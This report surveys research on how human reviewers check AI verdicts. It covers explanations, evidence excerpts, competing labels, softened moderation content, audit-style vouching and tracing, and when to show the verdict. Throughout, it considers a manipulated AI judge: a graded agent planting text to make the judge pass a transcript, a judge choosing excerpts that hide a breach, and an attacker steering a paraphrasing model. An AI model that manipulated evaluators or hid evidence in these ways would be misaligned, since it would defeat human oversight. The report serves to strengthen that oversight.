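The result was quite different when the screen showed the material needed to check the explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI answered four of them wrong. People who saw only its answer rejected it and found the right one in 27.5 percent of these cases. With an explanation written by ChatGPT-5, this rose to 47.5 percent, and agreement with the AI's correct answers rose from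 62.5 to 89.2 percent.

These explanations improved people's judgment on both kinds of case. A likely reason is that a logic question contains everything a person needs to test each step of an argument. Explanations did not improve judgment in the same paper's experiment with visual puzzles. Even on the logic questions, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

Easy access to evidence may also limit the harm. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents that opened in the same window. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. Those given no explanation accepted wrong verdicts 36 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those given one kind of explanation and 39 percent for those given another. These differences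 could be due to chance.

This seems to conflict with Irons and colleagues' result, but the people in Irons's explanation group couldn't open the article. Warren and colleagues also let people reject a verdict without committing to the opposite one, which makes it easier to be cautious. At the company, this would be like letting a reviewer send a transcript to a colleague instead of overturning the verdict.

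Explanations led people to read less. Of the participants who had one, 55 to 57 percent opened all the evidence documents, compared with 83 percent of those who had none. Reading less did no measurable harm in the experiment, but it could if the explanation came from a manipulated judge and the unopened document held the only evidence against it.

### Who chooses the excerpts

Excerpts work well in these experiments partly because much of the work is finding the right passage. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports that people answering questions about documents sometimes overlooked a negation or mistook the person who signed a document for the one who approved it. They almost never made these mistakes when they were looking at the right place.

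AI judges can also make errors when they have the right passage. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traced evidence through an automated fact-checker. When the evidence was easy to find, a single search retrieved all of it for 226 of 228 claims, and 56 of the 62 errors occurred even though the judge had the complete evidence. A reviewer who sees the same passages has a chance to correct such errors. In other tests, the collection often lacked the evidence or the search failed to find it, and excerpts would be of little help in those cases.

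Whoever selects the excerpts decides which facts the reviewer can use. In the failed-payment case, a judge that wrongly passed the transcript could show the identity check and leave out the earlier line that disclosed the balance. People are poor at noticing such omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people examine an AI's moral reasoning, found that they detected omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts.

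Jain and colleagues' evidence-only display does not remove this risk, because the AI that gave the verdict also selected the quotations. Their software guaranteed only that each quotation came verbatim from a web page. The selection did no detectable harm when the AI's mistakes were unintentional, and people could also look at the other search results or search for themselves. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the AI deliberately chose quotations to make a false verdict look correct.

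Even when a search isn't designed to mislead, its results depend on the query. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a fact-checking system that has a language model write an imaginary article about a claim, then searches for real documents that resemble it. They told the model to write either for or against the claim. Of all the documents the two versions retrieved, an average of only 42 percent appeared in both sets.

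The system's final verdicts hardly changed, so a slanted search doesn't always produce a wrong answer. But the experiment had no human participants, and a reviewer who reads three excerpts has less material than a system that searches thousands of documents. Bakke and Heggelund also found that the model sometimes refused to write in support of claims it treated as false, which can slant the search unintentionally.

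Irons and colleagues' excerpts had a milder form of the problem, because the search query included the AI's answer. For the claim that the study took place in Alberta, the search looked for paragraphs with matching words rather than the paragraph that best revealed the true location. This may help reviewers notice that nothing supports a wrong answer. But it can also leave out the support for a correct answer if the article words it differently, which may be one reason reviewers with excerpts rejected more correct answers than those with the full article.

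CSIRO uses a similar search in SCILIRE, its tool for building scientific datasets. According to *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026), experts see the three best-matching paragraphs with the matching words in bold, and can request an AI explanation. This is a reasonable way to find accidental extraction errors, but if someone has manipulated the answer, that answer also influences which paragraphs the expert sees.

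The safest approach is to choose excerpts by a rule that doesn't depend on the verdict. For the identity check, the company could always show every line up to the point where the check is complete, so the judge wouldn't choose what reviewers see. For other rules, it could run a fixed search for amounts, dates or account details. An agent could evade a word search by using unusual words, but text telling an AI to pass the transcript wouldn't affect the search.

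If the company needs an AI to find the passages, it can use one that doesn't know the verdict and ask it for the strongest evidence of both a breach and compliance. As with summaries, using a separate model reduces the dependence on the judge but doesn't eliminate it.

In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested a display that splits an AI's sentence into separate claims and lists supporting and contradicting excerpts for each one. Clicking on an excerpt opens the original paper at that passage. Fifteen students did one task with this display and another with a tool for asking questions about papers. Each time, they then rewrote an AI-generated claim from memory to reflect the evidence.

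A grader who didn't know which tool each participant had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 with the new display and 2.87 with the other tool. One participant said that with the other tool, they had to think of questions from the contradictory side themselves. The experiment measured how well people understood the evidence, not whether they caught wrong verdicts, and it relied on an AI to find and classify the excerpts. Still, the new display lets a reviewer see the text around an excerpt without searching the whole document.

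### When a reviewer needs the whole document

A few lines are often enough to check a simple fact. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people were similarly accurate with all three displays when they checked short answers, such as where a study took place. For answers that drew on several parts of the article, such as a list of threats or a summary of the main finding, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also more accurate than people with the three paragraphs, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

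The groups also made different mistakes on these answers. People who saw the explanation accepted too many, while people who saw the paragraphs accepted fewer than people who saw the article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred to reject an answer when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it. They decided to examine this split after seeing the main results, so the result is promising but not established.

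Logically, excerpts should be less reliable for checking that a list is complete than for checking the items on it. To confirm a list of three threats, a reviewer needs a passage for each one, but to know that the list is complete, they also need to know that the article mentions no others. Three paragraphs can support every item on the list while leaving out a fourth threat that appears elsewhere in the article. The finding that an AI judge can do nearly as well with a few sentences as with the full source applies to checking individual claims, for which the right sentences can be enough.

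By the same reasoning, the company's two verdicts need different amounts of evidence. A reviewer can confirm "Fail: the agent disclosed the balance before checking the customer's identity" from a few lines, if the excerpt shows the disclosure and the later check. To confirm "Pass: the agent disclosed nothing before the check," the reviewer must see everything before the check, because the claim is that something did not happen.

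Excerpts are therefore a sensible default for checking "fail" verdicts, provided the reviewer can open the full transcript when the excerpt might leave out something that excuses the agent. To check a "pass" verdict, the reviewer needs every part of the transcript where a breach could have occurred. That may be the first eight lines for an identity check, but it is the whole conversation for a rule such as "never promise a refund". Whole conversations take longer to read, so the company may have to check fewer of these passes.

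## Arguments for several labels, and softened content: evidence from content moderation

Most social media posts fit on one screen, so content moderators seldom have to choose between an excerpt and the whole document. Their work is difficult because they have to review many posts, apply detailed written rules and look at distressing material. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), professional moderators took an average of 18 seconds per post. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites research that links moderation work to burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder.

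An AI system usually reviews posts first and removes those it is most confident about. People handle the rest, along with users' appeals. The share left to people is shrinking at some companies. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI already does about half of Meta's content review. Employees have complained that the AI misses nuance and removes posts it shouldn't. Meta replies that its newest systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

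A moderator's screen may show the AI's predicted label, highlighted words or a rationale beside the post. It may also replace the post with an altered version. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, argue that AI help with each separate decision does not scale to the number of comments that moderators face. Even a few extra seconds per post add up to a lot of time, so a display has to be useful enough to justify the delay.

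### One recommended law or arguments for several

An AI can present several labels, with evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) call this approach evaluative AI in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*. The contrasting explanations in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment were a simple version of it, with two possible answers.

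Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested it on the reporting of illegal posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report content they believe is illegal, and users have to give reasons. The 450 participants, all living in Germany, used a simulated Facebook reporting form. Each saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones based on German court cases, which involved banned symbols, calls to commit crimes, incitement to hatred or illegal drug sales. For each illegal post, participants chose the legal provision it broke, explained their choice and recommended an action such as removal.

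The researchers divided the participants into three equal groups, who all chose from the same list of provisions:

- The first group had no AI help.
- The second saw one provision already highlighted, with a short reason.
- The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected.

For the two groups with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. The researchers planted three kinds of error. For a post inciting hatred against refugees, a near miss was a closely related provision, such as the one on public incitement to crime. An overly broad error stretched a related provision, such as the one on defaming religions, to cover the post. An irrelevant error was an unconnected provision, such as the one on violating privacy with photographs.

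The third group's arguments were balanced only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the strongest arguments supported the incorrect provision, and many of the other provisions had only weak arguments or placeholders.

| Measure | One recommendation | Arguments for several |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
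| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Chose a severe action, such as removal, after an error that was too broad | 81.5% | 91.7% |

The 28-point gain when the AI was wrong is far too large to be due to chance. The 4.7-point loss when the AI was right could be due to chance, but the researchers could not rule out a real loss.

They also scored how far each choice was from the right provision, from 0 for a correct answer to 3 for an irrelevant one. People who saw several arguments chose provisions closer to the right one. Much of this difference may reflect their higher accuracy, since correct answers score 0.

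The benefit depended heavily on the kind of error. After a near miss, the odds of choosing correctly were about 11 times as high with several arguments as with one recommendation. The published coefficients imply a ratio of about 4 after an error that was too broad, and about 0.8, or no advantage, after an irrelevant one. People are probably good at rejecting an irrelevant suggestion without help, but find a plausible wrong provision convincing until they see the alternatives.

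Arguments for several provisions did not improve the reasons that people wrote. Two trained raters scored the reasons for coverage of the legal elements, proportionality, depth and overall quality, and the scores did not differ reliably among the three groups. The paper's abstract suggests that a single recommendation can make people's reasons worse, but its results don't support that. The arguments also did not lead to milder action after errors that were too broad. Sekwenz and colleagues treat severe action in these cases as excessive, which is debatable because all the posts were illegal.

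The paper doesn't report how often people without AI chose the right provision, so the 74 percent may be no better than unaided judgment. Compared with the other AI display, the third group's display both added arguments and removed the recommendation. Jain and colleagues' success with an evidence-only display suggests that removing the recommendation could account for part of the improvement.

The participants were also ordinary users who spent more than three minutes on a report. Professional moderators know their rules far better and decide in seconds, so they might ignore the extra arguments or need them less. Because the researchers excluded people who reported harmless posts, the results mainly concern which provision a post breaks and provide little evidence about telling legal posts from illegal ones.

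### Alternatives beside a recommendation

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, come closer to separating the two changes. They asked 290 people to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. A control group worked without AI, and everyone else had help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Some saw the AI's recommendation, alone or with an explanation. Others saw the recommendation and could explore alternative interpretations, and another group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

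All three groups with a recommendation needed less evidence than the control group before they said the theme was present. The option to explore alternatives did not prevent this shift. Without a recommendation, the amount of evidence people needed did not differ significantly from the control group's.

This suggests that a screen should present competing labels instead of a recommended one. However, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate overall, and they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. The slightly lower threshold may also have been an improvement, because the control group was very reluctant to say that a theme was present (c was about 1.2).

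### When to offer competing labels

Sekwenz and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of when competing labels are worthwhile. Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong. Competing labels add 28 points of accuracy on those cases and cost 4.7 points on the rest, so the two displays are equally accurate when

0.28e = 0.047(1 − e)

This gives a break-even error rate, e, of about 14 percent. The customer-service company's AI judge is wrong only 1 percent of the time, so showing competing labels on every case would lower its reviewers' overall accuracy. But if accepting a wrong verdict is 20 times as serious as rejecting a right one, the break-even rate falls to about 0.8 percent, and competing labels become slightly better even for this company. These numbers are only illustrative, because they come from lay people choosing among German laws and don't account for the extra time that competing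 labels take.

It takes less work to offer competing labels only where the AI is often wrong. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues studied erred on about 40 percent of its least confident cases, well above either break-even point. Competing labels are also useful where rules overlap, because near misses are likely there. For example, if a transcript could show either an incomplete identity check or a complete one that came too late, the company could show the arguments for both, and for "no breach".

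Selecting cases for review by low confidence will miss those where a manipulated judge reports high confidence. If such a case does reach a reviewer, competing labels may still offer some protection, since 74 percent of people chose correctly even though the arguments favoured the wrong provision. But nobody had optimised those arguments to deceive, and participants could read the whole post. An attacker who controls the arguments could make the true label look absurd or leave it off the list of labels. The list should therefore come from the written policy, and the system that writes the arguments should not be given the verdict.

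### Which explanations save moderators time

Calabrese and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with professional moderators. They asked 25 moderators from Snapchat to judge 2,400 English posts each, mostly hate speech. Moderators saw a third of the posts with nothing added and a third with the general text of the rule the post supposedly broke. In the remaining third, coloured tags marked the relevant words and their role. In a post that called immigrants parasites, for example, tags would identify "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

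The general rule text made no difference to speed, and 92 percent of the moderators said they ignored it or looked at it only when in doubt. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent, which adds up to about an hour for every 2,700 posts. With tags, 36 percent of moderators became significantly faster and 12 percent slower, though all of the slower ones had seen the tags in their first round, when the task was still unfamiliar.

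Moderators' accuracy did not change significantly, even on posts with wrong explanations. This result offers limited reassurance, because only 80 of the 800 posts in each round could reveal harmful over-reliance on the AI. Those 80 were harmless posts that the AI presented as violations. Another 80 broke the rules but came with the wrong reasons, so a moderator who trusted the AI would still have reached the right decision. Calabrese and colleagues do not report how large an effect they could have missed. They also measured accuracy against labels that came largely from crowdworkers, although platforms usually treat professional moderators' decisions as the standard.

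Most importantly, the AI never presented a harmful post as harmless, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation would lead a professional to approve a harmful post.

*BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment with 454 crowdworkers, shows how that can happen. It gave people explanations of the prejudice that a post implied. Explanations by experts raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for explanations by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 described one post, a joke implying that people in Alabama marry their relatives, as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. Only 39.8 percent of the people who read that explanation alongside the full post judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 percent of those who had no explanation.

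### Hiding or softening the post

Showing reviewers the source material is harder to justify when the material can hurt them. Park and colleagues tested whether people can moderate hate speech without first reading the original words. They asked 80 people, 11 of whom had experience as moderators, to delete or keep 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful.

One group of 20 saw the original comments, with the targets highlighted and the offensive phrases underlined. A second group saw a grey box over each target, such as the word "women". A third saw milder paraphrases of the offensive phrases. The last group used the full HateBuffer system, which hid the targets and softened the phrases but let participants click to reveal the original words.

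The table gives each group's averages. Because half the comments were harmless, the share of harmless comments that people deleted can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall (the share of hateful comments deleted).

| Display | Accuracy | Hateful comments deleted | Harmless comments deleted (calculated) | Severity rating, 1 to 5 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 62% | about 4% | 3.94 | 18.1 |
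| Targets hidden | 75% | 54% | about 4% | 3.56 | 18.1 |
| Phrases softened | 80% | 67% | about 7% | 3.66 | 26.1 |
| Both, originals one click away | 79% | 71% | about 13% | 3.58 | 25.2 |

The differences in accuracy and recall could be due to chance, and with 20 people per group the experiment could have missed a moderate loss. Still, it gave no sign that people need to see the raw words first to make reasonable decisions.

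The last group had higher recall but also seems to have deleted more harmless comments, so the higher recall does not mean that its members were better at recognising hate speech. If deleting a hateful comment counts as a hit, c fell from about 0.7 with the original to 0.3 with the full system, and d′ fell from about 2.1 to 1.7. These are rough figures from group averages, but they fit the account of one participant who saw softened phrases. She told the researchers that she often deleted comments because she imagined the worst version of what the author might have written.

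The alterations did not achieve their main purpose in this short test. All four groups felt worse and more tired afterwards, by similar amounts, even though most people who saw softened phrases believed the softening had protected them. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra minutes and the effort of guessing the original words may have cancelled out the benefit. A test lasting a full working day might give a different result.

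People who saw altered comments also rated the hateful ones as less severe, even when the originals were one click away. A moderator who only decides between "delete" and "keep" may still reach the same decision. But if the penalty depends on severity, as in a choice between a warning and a ban, softened text could lead to lighter penalties.

### Why the original has to stay within reach

Sometimes the alteration hid important evidence. Some comments used slurs for their targets, which the grey boxes covered and the paraphrases replaced with neutral words. In interviews afterwards, people from those two groups reviewed their decisions and wanted to delete some comments they had kept, often ones with slurs. People with the full system could uncover the slurs and act on them. This is the best argument in the experiment for reversible alteration, which changes what reviewers see but keeps the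 original available.

But the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the altered text is wrong. GPT-4o wrote ten paraphrases of each comment, software discarded those whose meaning differed too much from the original, and two researchers picked the three most faithful. Participants also had no AI verdict to check. The results therefore show how people cope with accurate paraphrases that someone has already checked, and no platform could check the paraphrases of every post by hand.

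Suppose someone writing a threat adds text that makes the paraphrasing model turn "we know where she lives" into "we know who she is". The moderator would see an unremarkable comment and have little reason to open the original phrase. One participant with the full system said he opened original phrases only when the softened comment read awkwardly, so a fluent but false paraphrase would not prompt him to check. Another avoided the originals to spare himself stress and opened an offensive phrase only twice.

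A cover is safer than a paraphrase in this respect because the reviewer can see that something is missing. If an organisation uses paraphrases, ordinary software should compare them with the original and mark every change, so that the AI can't alter a phrase undetected.

### When the original should open first

An altered view is a reasonable default when the material is distressing and the decision doesn't depend on the exact words. Moderators should see the original first when the wording may break the rule, as with slurs and threats, or when the penalty depends on severity. They should also see it first when a user appeals, because the user will argue from what they wrote. Moderators who need protection in these cases can have a warning and a moment to prepare, which some of Park and colleagues' participants valued.

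Softening a post's content is a bigger problem when the AI has labeled the post harmless. A moderator who reads a softened version of a post labeled hateful knows what to look for and can click to the original to confirm the label. When the label is "harmless", a misleading paraphrase gives the moderator no reason to click. Moderators checking "harmless" verdicts for manipulation therefore need the original on the screen from the start.

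The customer-service company's transcripts are rarely distressing, but the company may want to mask customers' personal details. If it masks the date of birth that a customer gave, the reviewer can't compare it with the one on record, and so can't tell whether the agent was right to accept it. The company could let reviewers uncover both dates for that check and keep the other details hidden.

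## Tracing a verdict back to its documents: practice and evidence from auditing

A company writes its own financial statements, which summarise thousands of invoices, contracts and bank records. Auditors can't read every document, so they pick individual figures and documents and check that the two agree. A reviewer can do the same with an AI judge's verdict and its source material.

### Vouching, tracing and reperformance

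In vouching, an auditor works back from a recorded figure to the document behind it. If the sales ledger lists a $5,000 sale, the auditor opens the order and the delivery note to see whether the sale took place. In tracing, the auditor starts with a document, such as a supplier's bill, and looks for it in the records.

The direction of the check determines which errors the auditor can find. Vouching starts from entries in the record, so it can find entries that the documents don't support, such as an invented sale. Tracing starts from the documents, so it can find items missing from the record, such as a bill that the company left out to make its profit look larger. An auditor could vouch every entry in the ledger without discovering the missing bill, because the ledger has no entry for it.

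Likewise, vouching an AI judge's explanation finds statements that the transcript doesn't support, and tracing finds things in the transcript that the judge left out. Amazon Connect's justifications link from the AI's answer to points in the transcript, which is the direction for vouching. To trace, a reviewer also needs links from each relevant line of the transcript to the judge's finding about it.

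Both methods check facts, but a judge can have the facts right and still misapply a rule. Auditors deal with this through reperformance, in which they repeat a procedure that the company's staff carried out and compare the results. To reperform an AI judge's work, a reviewer applies the written rule to the facts without relying on the judge's reasoning.

Auditors record their tests and findings in working papers, which a second, usually more senior, auditor reviews. Carrasco (2016) found that junior auditors who had first done basic audit tasks spotted more planted mechanical errors than those who had only reviewed. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* reports that auditors assess risks less accurately when their working papers already contain material from the previous year. The customer-service company could therefore have its reviewers grade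 some transcripts from scratch as training, and give a second reviewer a blank form.

### Which evidence auditors should trust

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, ranks evidence by its source and how the auditor obtained it. The table pairs some of the standard's rules with their closest equivalents on a review screen.

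| Rule for auditors | Equivalent for a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly | Read the transcript in the company's own system, not the judge's quotation from it |
| A knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than internal sources alone | Prefer the customer's complaint to the agent's note about it |
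| An original is more reliable than a converted copy, whose reliability depends on controls over the conversion | Play the recording if the transcript came from speech recognition |
| Asking the company's staff is not sufficient evidence by itself | Don't accept a verdict because its explanation sounds right |

An auditor may use information that the audited company produced, but must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it so. If the company received electronic information from someone else and passed it on, the auditor must understand where it came from and test whether the company changed it, or test the controls over its handling. Likewise, if an agent uploads a customer's email as proof of identity, the reviewer should open the email in the mail system.

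AS 1105 also covers experts whom the audited company employs or hires. The more the company can influence an expert's judgment, the more persuasive the auditor's evidence about the expert's work must be. An AI judge resembles such an expert when it reads text written by the agent it is grading, because the agent can use that text to influence the verdict.

The PCAOB has amended its standards because auditors now use software to analyse whole sets of records. It expects the changes to make auditors who use such analysis less likely to sign off without enough evidence. The changes apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. Under the amended standards, the relevance of evidence depends partly on its level of detail. At the company, a single "pass" for a whole transcript is too coarse to vouch or trace, so the judge should give a separate verdict on each rule.

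Many other countries use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which is revising its standard on evidence, ISA 500. The IAASB (2026) released a draft in August and aims to finish the final version in late 2027, according to its work plan (2026). It has already finished revising its fraud standard, ISA 240. According to an IAASB (2025) fact sheet, auditors must now design their procedures without a bias towards evidence that either supports or contradicts management's claims. A screen that links a verdict only to the lines that support it would not meet that requirement.

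These standards are professional rules, and auditors do not always follow them. The standards also do not quantify how much more reliable one kind of evidence is than another.

### When auditors discount automated evidence

Most of the experiments on review screens show people following an AI too readily, but auditors sometimes do the opposite. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, found that auditors gave less weight to evidence against a client's estimate when the evidence came from an AI system rather than a human specialist. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the details.

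The participants were 170 senior associates at the four largest accounting firms, with an average of four years' experience. They audited a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans it doesn't expect to recover in full. Their firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some read that the firm's specialists had produced this evidence, and others read that an AI system had. The evidence was otherwise identical.

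When the bank had used a structured method based on market data, auditors proposed an average correction of $11.2 million with the AI's evidence and $19.8 million with the specialists' evidence, so attributing the evidence to an AI cut the correction by 43 percent. When the bank had relied on its loan officers' judgment, the averages were $19.9 million and $22.1 million, a difference that could be due to chance.

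The auditors who discounted the AI moved closer to the figure wanted by the bank they were auditing, even though the case materials showed that the bank had used only the two most aggressive of three property price indices. Their under-reliance on the AI did not make them more sceptical overall, because in this setting it meant relying too much on the bank.

The researchers had excluded 29 people who answered questions about the case materials incorrectly. With everyone included, there was no longer clear evidence that the AI's effect depended on the bank's method. Only 4 percent of the participants had used AI on an audit, and auditors who use it every day may react differently.

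Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* that experienced auditors give less weight to AI partly because it makes them feel that their skills are out of date. According to Moone's *Study* (2026), the researchers recruited auditors from major Dutch firms and ran two experiments in person, on paper. The auditors assessed a client's aggressive discount rate, which converts future income into a present value. A specialist criticised the rate in every case, but relied more heavily on AI in some cases than in others. Auditors who had just written about their weakest professional skills gave less weight to the advice that relied heavily on AI, while those who had written about their strongest skills did not.

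Peecher and colleagues recommend that firms reassure auditors about their existing skills. But the specialist's advice was always sound, so the experiments can't show whether reassurance helps auditors tell good advice from bad or just makes them accept more of it. Their published summary gives neither sample sizes nor effect sizes.

Auditors can also fail to act on a warning from their software. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes an experiment by Xiaoxing Li and colleagues with 173 audit practitioners. Each saw the output of a data-analysis test in which one part of a company's sales figures didn't fit the rest, a possible sign of fraud. Of those who had developed the test themselves, 54 percent asked for more work and took the matter to their supervisor or the company's management, compared with 26 percent when a colleague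 had developed it. A memo explaining how the colleague had built the test raised the lower figure to only 34 percent.

Reviewers at the company are like the people who inherited the test, because someone else chose the AI judge and wrote its instructions. A memo would be an easy improvement. Having reviewers help write the rubric might help more, though nobody in this experiment worked with an AI judge.

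Some findings point towards over-reliance. Gies Business' *Study* (2025) describes experiments in which auditors and people with business degrees relied more on an algorithm that learns from new data than on a fixed one, especially when the value they were estimating was highly uncertain. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports that auditors' judgment can be biased when they think a tool is sophisticated. This effect disappeared when a supervisor had voiced concern that auditors were overlooking signs of misstatement.

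Automation bias alone therefore can't explain how auditors respond to software. In the experiments by Commerford, Peecher and Li and their colleagues, auditors who erred usually left the client's figures alone, which avoids extra work and an argument. Reviewers at the company might similarly prefer to clear the agent. They would then accept wrong "passes", as automation bias predicts, but also overturn correct "fails". To detect this, the company should split the false rejection rate by verdict, as it does the catch rate.

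All three teams gave auditors sound evidence, so their results don't show how often auditors catch an AI's mistakes. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments on generative AI that address this question more directly.

### The Deloitte report for the Australian government

In 2025, Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The government paid 440,000 Australian dollars for it, according to Newsday (2025). After publication, Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited academic papers that don't exist. Fortune (2025) reports that the 237-page document also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment,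 and that a revised version disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI. Deloitte repaid part of the fee.

Vouching would have exposed the errors in this report, although it was a consulting report rather than a financial audit or an AI judge's verdict. DEWR has released emails in which a journalist pointed out that the report attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a ruling by "Justice Davis". The judge's name is Davies, and the sentences do not appear in the court's consent orders. A reviewer could have found this by searching the orders for the quotation. A reviewer could also have tried to open each academic paper the report cited, since a reference that leads to no document fails the check immediately.

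This could have been done before delivery. On July 1, department staff told Deloitte that some footnote links were broken, and described them as formatting issues. Those links may not have belonged to the invented references. But a reviewer can't check a claim against its source through a broken link, and should treat the claim as unsupported until someone finds the document.

In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) acknowledged that appropriate review and oversight had not taken place, so the case doesn't show that careful reviewers overlook such errors. The case is a reason for reviewers not to rely on the writer's account of what went wrong. According to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, Deloitte first assured the department that the problems were limited to footnotes and references, and did not disclose that generative AI was behind them. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework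 Assurance Review* (2025) carries a note of further corrections in February 2026.

Deloitte maintained that the first set of corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. To test that claim, a reviewer would have to reperform some of the work, not just check citations. For example, the reviewer could take one rule in the welfare policy and check whether the computer system applied it as the report described. Finding system problems that the report had left out would require tracing.

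### Checking one verdict in both directions

In the failed-payment case, the AI judge passed the transcript with the explanation, "The agent asked for two identifiers, and both matched the customer's record." The table lists the checks for the identity rule. Its times are planning assumptions, which the company should replace with its own measurements.

| Check | What the reviewer opens | Result | Minutes |
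|---|---|---|---|
| Trace account details to the judge's findings | Lines 1 to 8 | Line 4 reveals the balance, but no finding mentions it | 0.5 |
| Trace actions to the judge's findings | The action log | One action, the payment plan, after the identity check | 0.5 |
| Vouch "asked for two identifiers" | Line 7 | Supported | 0.25 |
| Vouch "both matched" | Line 8 and the customer's record | Supported | 0.75 |
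| Reperform the verdict | The rule, line 4 and line 8 | The disclosure came first, so the verdict should be "fail" | 0.5 |
| Second person repeats the first trace and the reperformance | Lines 1 to 8 and the rule | Same conclusion | 1 |

The first reviewer needs 2.5 minutes and the second one minute. A reviewer who only followed links from the explanation would spend a minute on the two vouching checks, find both statements true and approve a wrong verdict. Tracing the account details and reperforming the verdict also take a minute, and they reveal the breach. For a "pass", the reviewer should therefore trace first, though tracing takes about five minutes instead of half a minute when the rule covers the whole conversation.

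For a "fail", the reviewer should first vouch the alleged breach, then trace from other records to look for anything that excuses the agent. For example, the phone system's log might show that the customer had entered a PIN before reaching the agent, which the judge could not have found in the transcript.

Neither the excerpts nor the links from the transcript to the findings should depend on the judge. A fixed search for amounts, dates and account details can supply these links and highlight any matching line that no finding cites, such as line 4, which contains "$212". Ordinary software can also compare the number of messages on the screen with the number in the chat system, since a reviewer can't trace from a message that is missing from the transcript.

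## When the verdict appears and which cases reach the reviewer

An AI's verdict can mislead even a reviewer who has the whole transcript, especially if the reviewer sees the verdict before forming a view. An organisation therefore has to decide when to show the verdict, as well as which cases to send for review.

### Four times to show the verdict

There are four common workflows:

- Verdict first: the verdict is on the screen when the case opens.
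- Reviewer first: the reviewer records a decision, then sees the verdict and can change their mind.
- On request: the verdict stays hidden until the reviewer asks for it.
- Only on disagreement: the reviewer records a decision, and the verdict appears only if the AI reached a different one.

The main reason to delay showing reviewers the AI evaluator's verdict is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. A reviewer who opens a transcript marked "pass" may read it looking for reasons to agree.

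When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how strongly advice pulls on a person. If I is the person's first estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

If a reviewer gives a call 40 points, sees that the AI gave it 60 and settles on 55, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

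Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. The experts became more accurate on average, but wrong AI advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7 percent of the time.

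Moving about halfway towards good independent advice is usually sensible, so giving advice a large weight isn't necessarily a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues didn't vary when the advice appeared, so their experiment shows how strongly it influenced judgments but not whether delaying it helps. *First Impressions* (2026) varied the order in which readers saw customer reviews and AI summaries of them. The summaries influenced readers most when they came first, and much less once readers had seen the reviews.

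### Deciding before seeing the verdict

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think before they see an AI's advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds.

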